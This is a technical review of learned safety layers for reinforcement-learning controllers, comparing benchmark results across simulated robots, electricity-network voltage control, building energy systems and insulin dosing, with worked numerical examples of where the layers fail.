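The yes-or-no cost probably did as much damage as either of these features. The 2018 layer starts its forecast from the current value of a safety signal. In the retest, that value was the last cost, either 0 or 1, and the layer had to keep the forecast at or below 0.1.

Suppose a car has a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second (m/s), and an action $a$ between −1 and 1 changes its speed by $0.1a$ m/s in one step. With speed as the safety signal, the linear forecast is exact. At 1.45 m/s, the layer cuts full acceleration to $a = 0.5$, which takes the car to exactly 1.5 m/s.

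With a yes-or-no cost, the signal is 0 at 1.45 m/s, just as it is at a standstill. The network can still detect from the state that the limit is close, but the next cost jumps from 0 to 1 at $a = 0.5$, and the layer has to fit a straight line to that jump. If the training actions are spread evenly, the best line has a slope of 0.56, and the layer allows no more than $a = 0.18$, which is stricter than necessary. At 1.405 m/s, the car breaks the limit only if $a$ is above 0.95. The best line then has a slope of 0.07, so the layer allows full acceleration and the car breaks the limit by reaching 1.505 m/s.

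The layer does worst once the car is well over the limit. At 1.7 m/s, no action can bring the speed below 1.5 in one step, so the cost stays at 1 whatever the car does, and the correct slope is zero. The size of the correction is 0.9 divided by the estimated slope, so a small estimation error produces a very large correction in an arbitrary direction. With speed as the signal, the layer would brake as hard as possible.

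Zhang and colleagues chose this cost because a graded signal often has to be designed by hand for each task, and they wanted to know how the methods performed without one. The choice suits road collisions better than cooling plants, where a thermometer already provides a graded signal. It also affected the methods unequally, because the four rivals all learned safety critics. A critic's estimate of total future cost can rise gradually as a machine approaches danger, even if the cost on each step is only 0 or 1.

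### The Unrolling Safety Layer

One of those rivals was Zhang and colleagues' own replacement for the 2018 layer, the Unrolling Safety Layer. Its critic estimates

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} 0.99^k c_{t+k}\right]$$

where $c_{t+k}$ is the cost $k$ steps from now. The method accepts an action if $Q_c \le 0.1$. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead adds $0.99^k$ to the sum, which stays above 0.1 for 229 steps, so the critic can reject an action long before the damage occurs. But the sum is an average over possible futures. An action with a 5 per cent chance of an immediate violation and no later risk scores 0.05 and passes.

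The method uses the critic twice. During training, the controller minimises

$$-Q(s,\pi(s)) + 5\max\{0,\; Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - 0.1\}$$

where $\pi(s)$ is its proposed action and $Q$ is the expected future reward. This penalises proposals that the critic considers dangerous. In theory, a large enough penalty weight gives the same best controller as a strict constraint, but nobody knows how large it has to be, and in very dangerous states no finite weight may be enough. Zhang and colleagues used 5 throughout and found that larger values made little difference.

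The controller can still propose something dangerous, so a correction follows:

1. The software calculates $Q_c$ for the proposed action and leaves the action alone if the result is 0.1 or less.
2. Otherwise, it works out how $Q_c$ changes with each part of the action.
3. It moves the action in the direction that lowers $Q_c$ fastest, scaled so that the part that changes most moves by 0.05.
4. It repeats the calculation at the new action, up to 20 times in all.

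The slope is recalculated after every move, so the correction can follow a curved boundary that a single straight line would miss. Five moves were usually enough. A decision took 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop computer, compared with 0.8 for the 2018 layer. Twenty moves of 0.05 can change any part of the action by at most 1. If the action runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), the correction can take the car from full acceleration to coasting but not to braking.

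The complete method had violations on 0.63 per cent of steps on SpeedLimit, 0.17 on PathTracking and PandaPush, 0.85 on SafeDriving and none on Stabilization. These are large improvements, but in a plant whose controller acts every five minutes, 0.63 per cent would still mean a violation about every 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on two tasks. The table adds the 2018 layer's results from the main comparison. All figures are percentages of steps in violation after convergence.

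| Version | SpeedLimit | PathTracking |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained controller | 95.34 | 24.20 |
| Correction only | 38.87 | 0.62 |
| Penalty in training only | 5.05 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 2018 layer | 12.73 | 18.79 |

The correction-only version looks far ahead and follows curves, so it has neither of the faults that Zhang and colleagues identified. It did far better than the 2018 layer on PathTracking, as their explanation predicts, but three times worse on SpeedLimit.

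They attribute this to the controller's proposals being too far from any safe action for small moves to reach. The critic may add to the problem because, in the published algorithm, it predicts the total as if the controller's later proposals will go ahead uncorrected. If that controller speeds on 95 per cent of steps, the predicted total is close to 95 whatever the next action is, and no correction can bring it down to 0.1. On this task, teaching the controller to propose safer actions helped more than improving the safety layer.

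### GUARD: from a drone to a four-legged robot

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested the layer on nine simulated robots. Each robot had to reach goals, push a ball, chase targets and defend an area while avoiding eight hazards. A fifth task repeated the goal task with hazards that moved towards the robot. This gave 45 combinations of robot and task, each run with two random seeds.

The layer's data came from the first third of training, when the controller ran without protection. This phase lasted 2 million steps for most of the robots and 10 million for the Ant and the Walker. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes would take 19 years to complete 2 million steps.

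Zhao and colleagues make conflicting general statements about safety layers. They write that layers reduce cost more than the other methods do, but later rank layers as the least safe group. Their result tables are more informative. The table below covers the goal task with fixed hazards. Cost is the total per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and the last column compares the reward with that of the unconstrained controller.

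| Robot | Motor commands | Cost, no layer | Cost, with layer | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 7.46 | 3.52 | 73% |
| Swimmer | 2 | 11.41 | 4.45 | 29% |
| Three-joint arm | 3 | 23.86 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Drone | 4 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Six-joint arm | 6 | 15.01 | 14.18 | 48% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 6 | 7.35 | 8.94 | 80% |
| Humanoid (two legs) | 8 | 8.23 | 10.15 | 78% |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 7.97 | 45.98 | 41% |
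| Walker (two legs) | 10 | 9.81 | 12.74 | 71% |

The layer cut the cost by 98 per cent on the three-joint arm and 88 per cent on the drone, though both robots also earned much less reward. On the Ant, it multiplied the cost by almost six. A method that adjusts a penalty weight during training had a lower cost than the layer on all nine robots except the drone and the three-joint arm.

The other tasks show a similar pattern. The layer lowered the cost in 30 of the 45 combinations and raised it in the other 15. Twelve of the increases occurred with the four robots that have legs. The cost fell in every combination with the drone or the three-joint arm.

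Zhao and colleagues blame the linear forecast, which becomes less accurate when a robot's motion is strongly nonlinear. For example, the same torque on a leg pushes the body forward if the foot is on the ground but only swings the leg if the foot is in the air, and the torque itself can determine whether the foot touches down during the step. More data does not fix this, because even the best linear fit cannot capture such changes in the torque's effect. The Ant had five times as much warm-up data as the drone and a far worse result. Its cost may have risen so much because bad corrections disrupted its walking and left it standing inside hazards, where cost keeps accumulating.

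The effect of the number of motors is harder to judge because every legged robot here has at least six. Results were mixed for the six-joint arm, which has no legs. The layer barely changed the arm's cost on the goal task with fixed hazards, cut it by 58 to 80 per cent on three other tests, and more than doubled it when the arm had to push a ball. Extra joints seem to make the layer less reliable, but there is no clear number at which it stops working.

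GUARD also included the Unrolling Safety Layer, but the paper describes only its correction step, not the penalty in the controller's training. This version made little difference on most of the robots. On the goal task, for example, the Ant's cost rose from 7.97 to 9.22 and the Walker's from 9.81 to 9.95. This fits separate tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which correction alone failed on a four-legged robot.

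### How much the retests count against the 2018 design

The layer worked well on different machines in the two benchmarks. GUARD's drone was one of its best cases, while the quadrotor in SafeRL-Kit had the highest violation rate of any machine with the layer. The four-legged robots had the largest reduction in SafeRL-Kit but the largest increase in GUARD, so the type of machine can't fully explain the layer's results.

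The task's reward probably matters too. The unconstrained quadrotor spent between a quarter and a half of its time outside the permitted rectangle, presumably because it was rewarded for following a circle that extended beyond it. GUARD's drone task gave little incentive to enter hazards, and the drone rarely entered one even without a safety layer. A cooling plant that saves the most energy right at its temperature limit is more like the quadrotor.

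Neither retest reproduced the conditions under which the layer had worked. SafeRL-Kit used a yes-or-no cost, which leaves no room for the margin that Dalal and colleagues kept from the real boundary. The GUARD paper doesn't state whether its cost is graded. The training data also differed. Dalal and colleagues relied on the variety of uniformly random actions. In SafeRL-Kit, the layer learned from the actions of the controller it was supposed to correct, and in GUARD from those of an unconstrained controller. These actions are probably less varied, although they are closer to what a real plant's logs contain.

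The aims also differed. The 2018 layer was meant to prevent violations from the first training episode. Zhang and colleagues state that they wanted a safe final controller and did not rule out violations during training. Both benchmarks let the controller run unprotected while the layer learned, so their totals for the whole of training are weak evidence about a layer that is ready before training starts. The unprotected period doesn't explain the converged results, because by then the layer had been active for most of training.

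The retests refute the idea that an engineer can add the 2018 layer to any controller and expect few violations, and they show that the layer can make a machine less safe than having no layer. The original claim still stands for systems with a graded signal, varied data and actions whose effects are quick and nearly linear. GUARD's results for the drone and the three-joint arm give this narrower claim some independent support.

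### Newer layers and newer benchmarks

Recent general benchmarks mostly test other methods. *HASARD* (2025), which tests controllers that work from camera images, has no learned safety layer among its six baselines. The baseline analysis in *CRAX* (2026) likewise concentrates on methods that build safety into the controller's training. On the benchmark's two harder levels, only a method with an adjustable penalty weight met every cost limit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, still correct the controller's actions, in simulated driving at junctions without traffic lights. They note that projection depends heavily on accurate risk estimates. Their method tightens or relaxes its constraints according to how uncertain the controller is, and they report that it balanced safety and efficiency better than other safe-RL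 methods.

Newer layers address the faults found in the retests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* keeps the quick closed-form correction but applies it to a critic trained on whether the system stays safe over a longer period. It also calculates the slope at the proposed action, which makes the linear forecast more accurate near that action.

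*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a learned layer can handle many joints. It tested a layer on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without touching a protected area. The layer reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the reward the controller earned without it. The paper also demonstrated the layer on a physical robot.

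The method starts from a graded measure of harm, $h(s)$, which is positive when the robot violates a limit and larger when the violation is worse. Its critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best to avoid harm afterwards:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

The worst harm is thus the greater of the present harm and the worst harm that follows from the next state $s'$. A second network learns to make the smallest change to the proposed action that brings the estimated worst harm below zero with some margin. If no action can do that, the network aims for the least harm. The simulated robot learned to fall away from the person it was protecting when it was pushed too hard to recover. The controller trains with the layer in place, so it learns to work with the corrections.

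This result rules out a general limit on learned layers at six or eight motors. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because *FAITH* replaced the yes-or-no cost, the one-step forecast and the linear model together, and its comparisons did not include the 2018 layer. Its proof that the controller loses nothing by training behind the layer assumes a perfect layer. *FAITH* describes the learned critic as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

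## Electricity and energy systems: constraints learned from operating data

Electricity networks should suit a learned safety layer better than four-legged robots do, because voltmeters give graded readings, voltages respond almost linearly to small changes in power, and power companies have years of records. But the records come from equipment that operators and automatic rules kept within its limits, so they contain little about what happens near a limit.

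### Predicting the voltage at every bus

A distribution network carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Engineers call its junctions buses. They express voltage per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 per unit is 5 per cent above nominal. Power fed in by solar panels and batteries raises nearby voltages, and heavy demand lowers them.

In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025) trained controllers for five buildings on a standard simulated network of 33 buses. Each building had 150 kW of solar panels and a 25 kWh battery, and could cut its net demand by up to half. The controllers earned money by cutting demand or discharging batteries when the grid needed power. The method assumes that the building owners don't know the network's layout or line properties, since that information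 belongs to the network operator. A linear regression therefore predicts the voltage at all 33 buses from the buildings' readings and proposed actions. A projection then makes the smallest joint change to the actions that brings every predicted voltage within its limits.

The linear model has a basis in physics. If $v$ is the squared voltage, the voltages at the two ends of a line are related by

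$$v_m = v_n - 2(RP + XQ) + (R^2 + X^2)\,\ell$$

where $R$ and $X$ are the line's resistance and reactance, and $\ell$ is the squared current. $P$ is active power, which does useful work, and $Q$ is reactive power, which flows back and forth and shifts the voltage. The last term is usually small, and without it the relation is linear in power. The regression can learn the combined effect of all the lines without being told $R$ or $X$.

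Mylonas and colleagues generated the training data by solving the power-flow equations for a wide range of demand patterns, rather than collecting them from a working network. These simulations can cover conditions that an operator would never allow, but solving the equations requires the line data that the method is meant to do without. A real group of building owners would have to learn from meter readings at all 33 buses, although their buildings are at only five. The team left incomplete measurements to future work.

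On held-out examples, the average error was 0.00138 per unit, or about 17 volts on this 12,660-volt network, and the model explained 99.3 per cent of the variation in voltage. These are good figures, but Luo and colleagues found that a model can have a low error without learning what the actions do. Mylonas and colleagues give no worst-case error, and their projection has no margin. If errors in both directions are equally common, about half of the actions that the projection moves to a predicted limit will slightly violate the real limit.

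### A clean week and a harder test

In one simulated test week, the controllers with the safety layer had no voltage violations, while two sets of controllers without it, trained by different RL methods, had one and three. The controllers with the layer also had a higher net benefit, 12 per cent below that of an optimiser with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 15 and 16 per cent below for the other two sets.

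The week was a weak test of the safety layer, since even controllers without it almost never broke a limit. If the controllers acted hourly, a week without violations is 168 steps, which is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with violations in up to 1.8 per cent of hours. The competing controllers also faced only a small penalty for voltage violations. At 1 euro per unit of voltage, exceeding a limit by 0.01 per unit cost one cent, while exceeding the limit on demand cuts cost 10 euros per kilowatt-hour.

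Mylonas and colleagues also report zero violation cost throughout training. But as printed, their cost formula sums the differences from the limit over a whole episode before comparing the total with zero, so hours below the limit can cancel hours above it. The software also adds exploration noise after the projection, as in the collision-avoidance experiments of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues. A low violation rate under correction shows that exploration was safer, but does not by itself show that the learned controller is safe without correction. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) makes this point about actions corrected by a person, and it applies here too.

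Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control*. They used another 33-bus network, in the same simulation benchmark from which Mylonas and colleagues took their load profiles. Their controllers set the reactive power of six solar installations to counter voltage swings caused by sunshine and evening demand. A neural network trained on data from uniformly random actions predicts the next voltage at every bus. The safety layer calculates how these predictions change with small changes to the proposed action, then finds the smallest correction that satisfies slightly tightened limits.

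With the layer, every voltage was in range on about 95 per cent of steps in almost every month, a higher share than with any of the three unprotected methods. On a network of 322 buses, the layer substantially raised the figure for May to August, when solar output is highest, but only to about 80 per cent. The published rates don't separate violations caused by prediction errors from those that occurred because the inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, had too little capacity to hold every voltage in range. Either way, the absence of violations in the other 33-bus study is probably due partly to an easier task.

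### SAVER: a safety layer that is not learned

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, used RL to control reactive power on a simulated 13-bus network and corrected its actions by projection. Only the controller is learned. The safety layer calculates the squared voltages from

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_0 + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{X}\mathbf{q}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are the active and reactive power fed in at each bus. The matrices $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{X}$ come from the layout of the network and the properties of its lines, which the method assumes are known. Several voltages often reach their limits together, so Chen and colleagues used a full solver instead of the 2018 formula, which allows only one active constraint.

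The share of out-of-limit voltages fell from 10.82 per cent to 0.01 per cent over 14,420 test samples. The corrected controller used about 19 per cent more reactive power. Each decision took 19 milliseconds with the layer and 9 without it, and the controller had six seconds to make it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the few remaining violations may have occurred because the linear equation was too inaccurate or because no available action was safe.

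This was a much more severe test than the main case, because the unprotected controller broke limits often. It shows that a linear model can be accurate enough for projection to work, but not what happens when the line data are wrong. Gao and Yu (2022) write in *Model-Augmented Safe Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* that utilities' network records are usually neither complete nor accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{X}$ from operating data when they are unknown, but left the extra margin for estimation errors to future work. A safety layer built that way would be learned, and would depend on data as the others do.

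### What operating logs leave out

Gao and Yu tried to learn the safety layer from the kind of data that a utility would have. Their controller operates capacitors and tap changers, which are switches on transformers that raise or lower the voltage in steps. The layer predicts a single number, the largest deviation from nominal voltage anywhere on the network:

$$\max_i |V_i - 1| \approx \phi_0(s) + \sum_k \phi_k(s)\, a_k$$

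Neural networks compute the $\phi$ terms from the state $s$. Unlike the 2018 forecast, this one includes a term, $\phi_0$, for effects that do not depend on the action. The layer must keep the result below 0.05.

They pre-trained it on 1,000 hours of data, about six weeks. The demand figures came from real smart meters in London. They found no public records of tap positions, so they generated these with a conventional optimiser, which rarely moved the taps and tended to move them in step with demand. They deliberately kept this lack of variety to reproduce the difficulty of real data.

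Suppose that each extra megawatt of demand lowers the voltage by 0.02 per unit and each tap step raises it by 0.01. An automatic rule moves the taps up two steps for every extra megawatt, so every record shows a voltage of exactly 1.00. Because the two effects always cancel, the records don't reveal what the taps do, and a model in which neither demand nor taps affect the voltage fits them perfectly. If demand then rises by 2 megawatts and an RL controller proposes lowering the taps two steps below their normal position, the model forecasts 1.00. The real voltage is 1.00 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.94, which is below the usual limit of 0.95.

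A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, because it adds few hours near a limit, if any. If a voltage comes close to its limit in one hour out of a thousand, six weeks of logs contain about one example. A controller trained for profit will push the system toward such states. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that safe-RL methods, including safety layers, may settle near the constraint boundary because the reward is highest there, unless they also account for uncertainty.

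Gao and Yu address the link between demand and tap positions by adding a second penalty to the training, alongside the prediction error. It penalises the mutual information between the $\phi$ terms and the tap positions, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. This discourages the network from inferring the tap position from the demand instead of learning what the taps do. They also train ten versions of the predictor and require an action to satisfy all of them, which makes the layer more cautious.

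They chose a good test for the predictor. To imitate an exploring controller, they drew 70 per cent of the tap positions in the test set at random and the other 30 per cent from the same distribution as the training data. The penalty clearly reduced the error on all three simulated networks. But the errors they plot during training range from roughly 0.015 to 0.06 per unit, while the whole permitted deviation is 0.05. These errors are not strictly comparable with the 0.00138 in the main case, because the networks and the predicted quantity differ, but the gap suggests that an error figure can depend heavily on whether the test includes actions the old control would not have taken.

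The layer performed better in operation than might be expected from these errors. It kept voltages acceptable in the first week on the two networks for which Gao and Yu show weekly results, while two RL methods without a layer made unsafe moves as they explored. Small violations still occurred, and Gao and Yu state that the method cannot guarantee strict compliance. Part of the success may come from the layer's continued training on new data, including the effects of the controller's exploration. Unlike Mylonas and colleagues, Gao and Yu add exploration noise before the correction, so the layer checks the action with the noise included.

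The equipment then rounds each corrected action to the nearest tap. On a regulator with steps of 0.01 per unit, rounding can shift the voltage by up to 0.005 per unit, a tenth of the permitted deviation. On these networks, the safety layer mattered most at the start of the 4,000-hour simulation, when it had the least data, and by the last week every method had zero violations, with or without a layer.

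### Refitting the constraints as data arrive

Another approach is to start with rough engineering formulas and correct them during operation. Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues tested this in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (2023) on a simulated site with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, heat storage, a battery, solar panels and a wind turbine. Every 15 minutes, an RL controller sets the equipment to minimise energy costs. The main constraint is that heat production must equal heat demand. This is stricter than a voltage limit because an error in either direction breaks it and no margin can absorb it.

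The layer starts with a projection, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that balances supply and demand. Suppose demand is 1.2 megawatts and the controller proposes 0.8 from the CHP unit and 0.6 from the boiler. The total is 0.2 too high, so the projection changes the outputs to 0.7 and 0.5. If the controller proposes turning both units off, the nearest balanced action is 0.6 from each. This even split meets demand but doesn't depend on what each unit costs to run. An untrained controller makes such proposals often.

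Ceusters and colleagues therefore set a threshold on the size of the correction:

$$d = \min_{a} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the proposal and $a$ ranges over the actions that the layer classifies as feasible. With actions measured in megawatts, $d$ is 0.01 for the first proposal in the example and 0.36 for the second. If $d$ is above the threshold, the layer discards the proposal and applies a backup rule, which runs the CHP unit first and uses the boiler for the rest. This combination is called OptLayerPolicy. The threshold improves performance, but it does not detect unreliable predictions, because a proposal can be very close to an action that the layer wrongly classifies as feasible.

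Even a simple backup rule needs checking. At a demand of 1.1 megawatts, this one, as printed, sets the CHP unit to its maximum of 1.0 and the boiler to 0.1, which is below the boiler's minimum output of 0.2.

The second method, GreyOptLayerPolicy, adds the refitting. It treats each constraint as the sum of a fixed formula and an unknown correction. Neural networks learn the corrections for the heat pump and the heat store, whose formulas were the least accurate. The software refits them every week for the first month and every four weeks after that.

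The table compares the methods. Utility combines energy cost with the mismatch between heat supply and demand, and is scaled so that an unconstrained RL controller scores 100 per cent after training. The last column gives the average mismatch as a percentage of the range of heat demand. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Initial utility | Utility after training | Heat mismatch after training |
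|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained RL | 35.7% | 100.0% | 8.1% |
| OptLayer (projection only) | 86.1% | 103.4% | 2.3% |
| SafeFallback (backup rule only) | 95.3% | 102.8% | 3.9% |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 2.4% |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 2.5% |

The threshold raised initial utility from 86.1 to 92.4 per cent, but the backup rule scored 97.2 per cent when it ran the site without an RL controller. After training, the threshold gave no advantage over projection alone. Refitting raised utility to 104.9 per cent, compared with 103.4 per cent for OptLayer, but it overtook OptLayer only after about 17 months of simulated operation, in a training run equivalent to ten years.

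Refitting made the constraint models much more accurate. The average error of the heat pump model fell from 3.64 to 1.14 per cent of the output range (from 36 to about 11 kilowatts), and that of the heat store model fell from 4.18 to 2.21 per cent. But the real mismatch between supply and demand, at 2.5 per cent, was marginally higher than with the fixed formulas.

Ceusters and colleagues explain that producing heat costs money, so the controller cuts production as far as the safety layer allows and exploits any error left in the constraint models. Lowering the average error doesn't prevent this. The old formulas also wrongly flagged more proposals as unsafe, and each flag carried a penalty, so the controller learned to be more cautious than necessary. Refitting the formulas removed some of that caution, and the benefit was lower costs rather than fewer violations. Some mismatch would remain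 even with perfect constraint models, because the simulation leaves out the fast controllers that correct small errors within each 15-minute step.

The refitting data add to the problem because they include only actions that the safety layer allowed or substituted. If a model is too optimistic, the controller exploits the error and the plant violates the constraint, so refitting can usually correct a dangerous error only after it has caused a violation. Errors that make a model too pessimistic are harder to correct because the layer blocks the actions that would reveal them.

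Ceusters and colleagues promise hard constraints, but the guarantee covers only the constraints as modelled. In their conclusion, they also urge care in putting learned functions inside the optimisation. Exact solvers do not handle neural networks easily. With refitted constraints, decisions took 1.9 seconds on average and 10 seconds at most, compared with an average of 0.26 seconds for OptLayerPolicy. That is acceptable for a system that acts every 15 minutes, but they used small networks for only two devices, and they list a faster method as future work.

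### Ageing equipment and rewired networks

A constraint model that starts out accurate can become wrong as the plant changes, and Ceusters and colleagues give declining efficiency as a reason for refitting. If a 1-megawatt heat pump loses 5 per cent of its output, it falls 50 kilowatts short at full load, which is more than the average error of the original formula. If the loss builds up over a year, though, it adds only about 4 kilowatts between refits, so refitting on this schedule should correct for it. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it measures how well refitting corrects a model that was wrong from the start.

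Networks can also change suddenly. Su and colleagues note that outages, fault isolation and planned reconfiguration alter a network's behaviour and constraints. Suppose a safety layer has learned that each extra kilowatt a site feeds in raises the local voltage by 0.0002 per unit, and the voltage is now 1.03 per unit. The layer permits another 100 kilowatts because it predicts that the voltage will rise to the limit of 1.05 but not exceed it. If the operator has just rerouted the supply through lines with twice the resistance, the voltage actually reaches 1.07.

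Refitting every four weeks would leave the old model in use for up to 2,688 decisions. Even then, a refit on all the stored data would change the model only slowly, because after a year of operation, one month of data from the rewired network makes up one example in 13. The layer would need a signal that the network had changed, and would then have to discard the old data and use another safeguard until it had enough new data. Gao and Yu assume a fixed layout with no load transferred from neighbouring circuits, and Mylonas and colleagues report no test on an altered network. Filters that simulate each action on a current model of the grid, such as the one in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), avoid this dependence on training data, but someone has to keep the grid model up to date.

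### Simulation and field evidence

All of these violation rates come from simulations, although several use real demand or solar data. In most, the same simulator produced the training data and ran the test, so a low error partly reflects how well the model learned the simulator. Ceusters and colleagues deliberately gave their layer simpler equations than those of the simulated plant, which makes their test more realistic in this respect.

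RL has run real energy equipment. Su and colleagues describe a system that tunes four gas turbines, a building in northern Europe where heating and cooling costs fell by 54 per cent, and pilot tests at small data centres that cut annual electricity use by nearly 12 per cent. They conclude that deployments so far are low-risk and small in scale. They don't distinguish safe RL from ordinary RL in their list, so the savings provide little evidence about any particular safety method.

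Large coal-fired plants are the clearest case of learning from real logs. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller entirely offline, on historical data and filtered output from a simulator fitted to the same data, and deployed it in four plants in China. According to Su and colleagues, the models used one to two years of records, and combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52 per cent in trials lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Trials this short could not reveal rare failures or the effects of ageing. The method discourages violations through a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, and has no layer that corrects actions. The cooling trials of Luo and colleagues are still the closest field evidence for a learned layer.

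Su and colleagues defend training in simulation by arguing that grid operators already rely on detailed models to choose their actions, and that models accurate enough for those decisions should be accurate enough to train a controller. The argument is reasonable where operators maintain such models and check them constantly. It is weaker for local distribution networks, where records are often wrong and where most of the safety layers described here would operate. Su and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet comprehensively measured how differences between simulated and real power systems affect safety.

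## Insulin dosing: a learned layer on patients it has not seen

An insulin controller faces a different system with every new patient, whereas energy equipment drifts from its model over months. Patients differ widely in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food, and the controller observes neither directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how much safety controllers lose on simulated patients outside their training, and how much of that loss a learned layer recovers.

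### One training patient and nine new ones

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes produce none, and in type 2 the body produces some but responds to it weakly. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and anything below 54 is dangerously low. An injected dose keeps working for hours, so a second dose given too soon adds to the first and can cause a low long after it is given. A one-step forecast like the 2018 layer's would cover only five minutes here, so it would miss the delayed low.

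The simulator contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, each in three versions: type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes the controller receives 14 numbers, including the glucose reading and the insulin still active from earlier doses. It then recommends an extra dose, something to eat, both or neither. The simulator itself blocks insulin when the reading is below 70 and allows at most eight doses a day.

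Kwon and colleagues trained controllers with eight safe-RL algorithms that aim to keep expected cost within a budget. Each controller trained on one patient for 5 million steps, or about 47 simulated years. It then ran for seven days on each of the nine other patients in the same age group, with no further training. The table shows the share of time in the target range and a risk index, which is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches 7.7 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL.

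| Algorithm | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
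| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, never learned the task, so it had no performance to lose.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that enforcing constraints during training has a structural limitation, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They trained the controller on a single patient to represent the scarcity of medical data, so its training included no examples of how patients differ. They did not test a controller trained on five patients, which might have lost much less.

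### Fitting the forecast to a new patient

Kwon and colleagues call their layer a shield, but its forecasts come from a model fitted to data. For each candidate dose, a neural network predicts glucose over the next two hours in 24 steps. It produces several forecasts, each a different pattern of change, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the patient:

$$\hat y_{T+P} = y_T + \sum_{i=1}^{P} (G w^*)_i, \qquad w^* = \arg\min_w \lVert \tilde G w - \tilde y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

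Here $y_T$ is the current glucose and the columns of $G$ are the patterns. The vector $\tilde y$ holds the changes recorded in the patient's recent history, and $\tilde G$ holds each pattern's forecasts for the same periods. The weights $w^*$ therefore give the mixture of patterns that best fits the recorded changes, with a small penalty on large weights. Finding them takes one least-squares calculation and no retraining.

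Suppose there are two patterns. After an earlier dose, they would have forecast falls of 60 and 20 mg/dL, and the patient's glucose fell by 50. After a snack, they would have forecast rises of 30 and 40, and it rose by 32.5. Ignoring the small term, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 fit both records exactly. The patient's glucose is now 140 mg/dL, and the patterns forecast falls of 80 and 30 for the proposed dose. With the fitted weights, the personal forecast is a fall of 67.5, to 72.5. Equal weights would give a fall of 55, to 85. The layer penalises doses forecast to take glucose below 80, so it penalises this dose with the fitted weights but would not with equal weights.

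Across the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, personal weights reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with fixed average weights. This somewhat understates the benefit, because Kwon and colleagues calculated the average from the test patients. Still, most of the error on new patients remains after adaptation. The layer also relies on fixed rules until it has enough history to forecast.

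### An error of 3 or an error of 30

The predictor learned from 15 simulated days of glucose records per age group, generated by a controller trained with CPO. The paper does not state which patients the records came from. On five further days, its average error over the two-hour forecast was 2.82 mg/dL, lower than the error of two other networks.

Errors were much larger in the test of personal weights. On unseen patients, the average error with adaptation was between 8 and 9 for adolescents and adults with type 2 diabetes, 12.8 for adults with type 1, 16.3 for adolescents with type 1 and 30.0 for children with type 1. Kwon and colleagues do not explain why these errors are so much larger than the 2.82 in the first test. The most likely explanation is that the first test used patients or conditions close to those in the training data.

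The difference matters because the safety margin is based on the lower error. The layer enforces a minimum of 80 mg/dL instead of 70, and this margin of 10 mg/dL is roughly twice the root-mean-square error from the first test, 4.42. If errors were normally distributed around zero, a forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 1 per cent of the time with that error. With the errors on unseen type 1 patients, this would happen about 27 per cent of the time for adults and 40 per cent for children.

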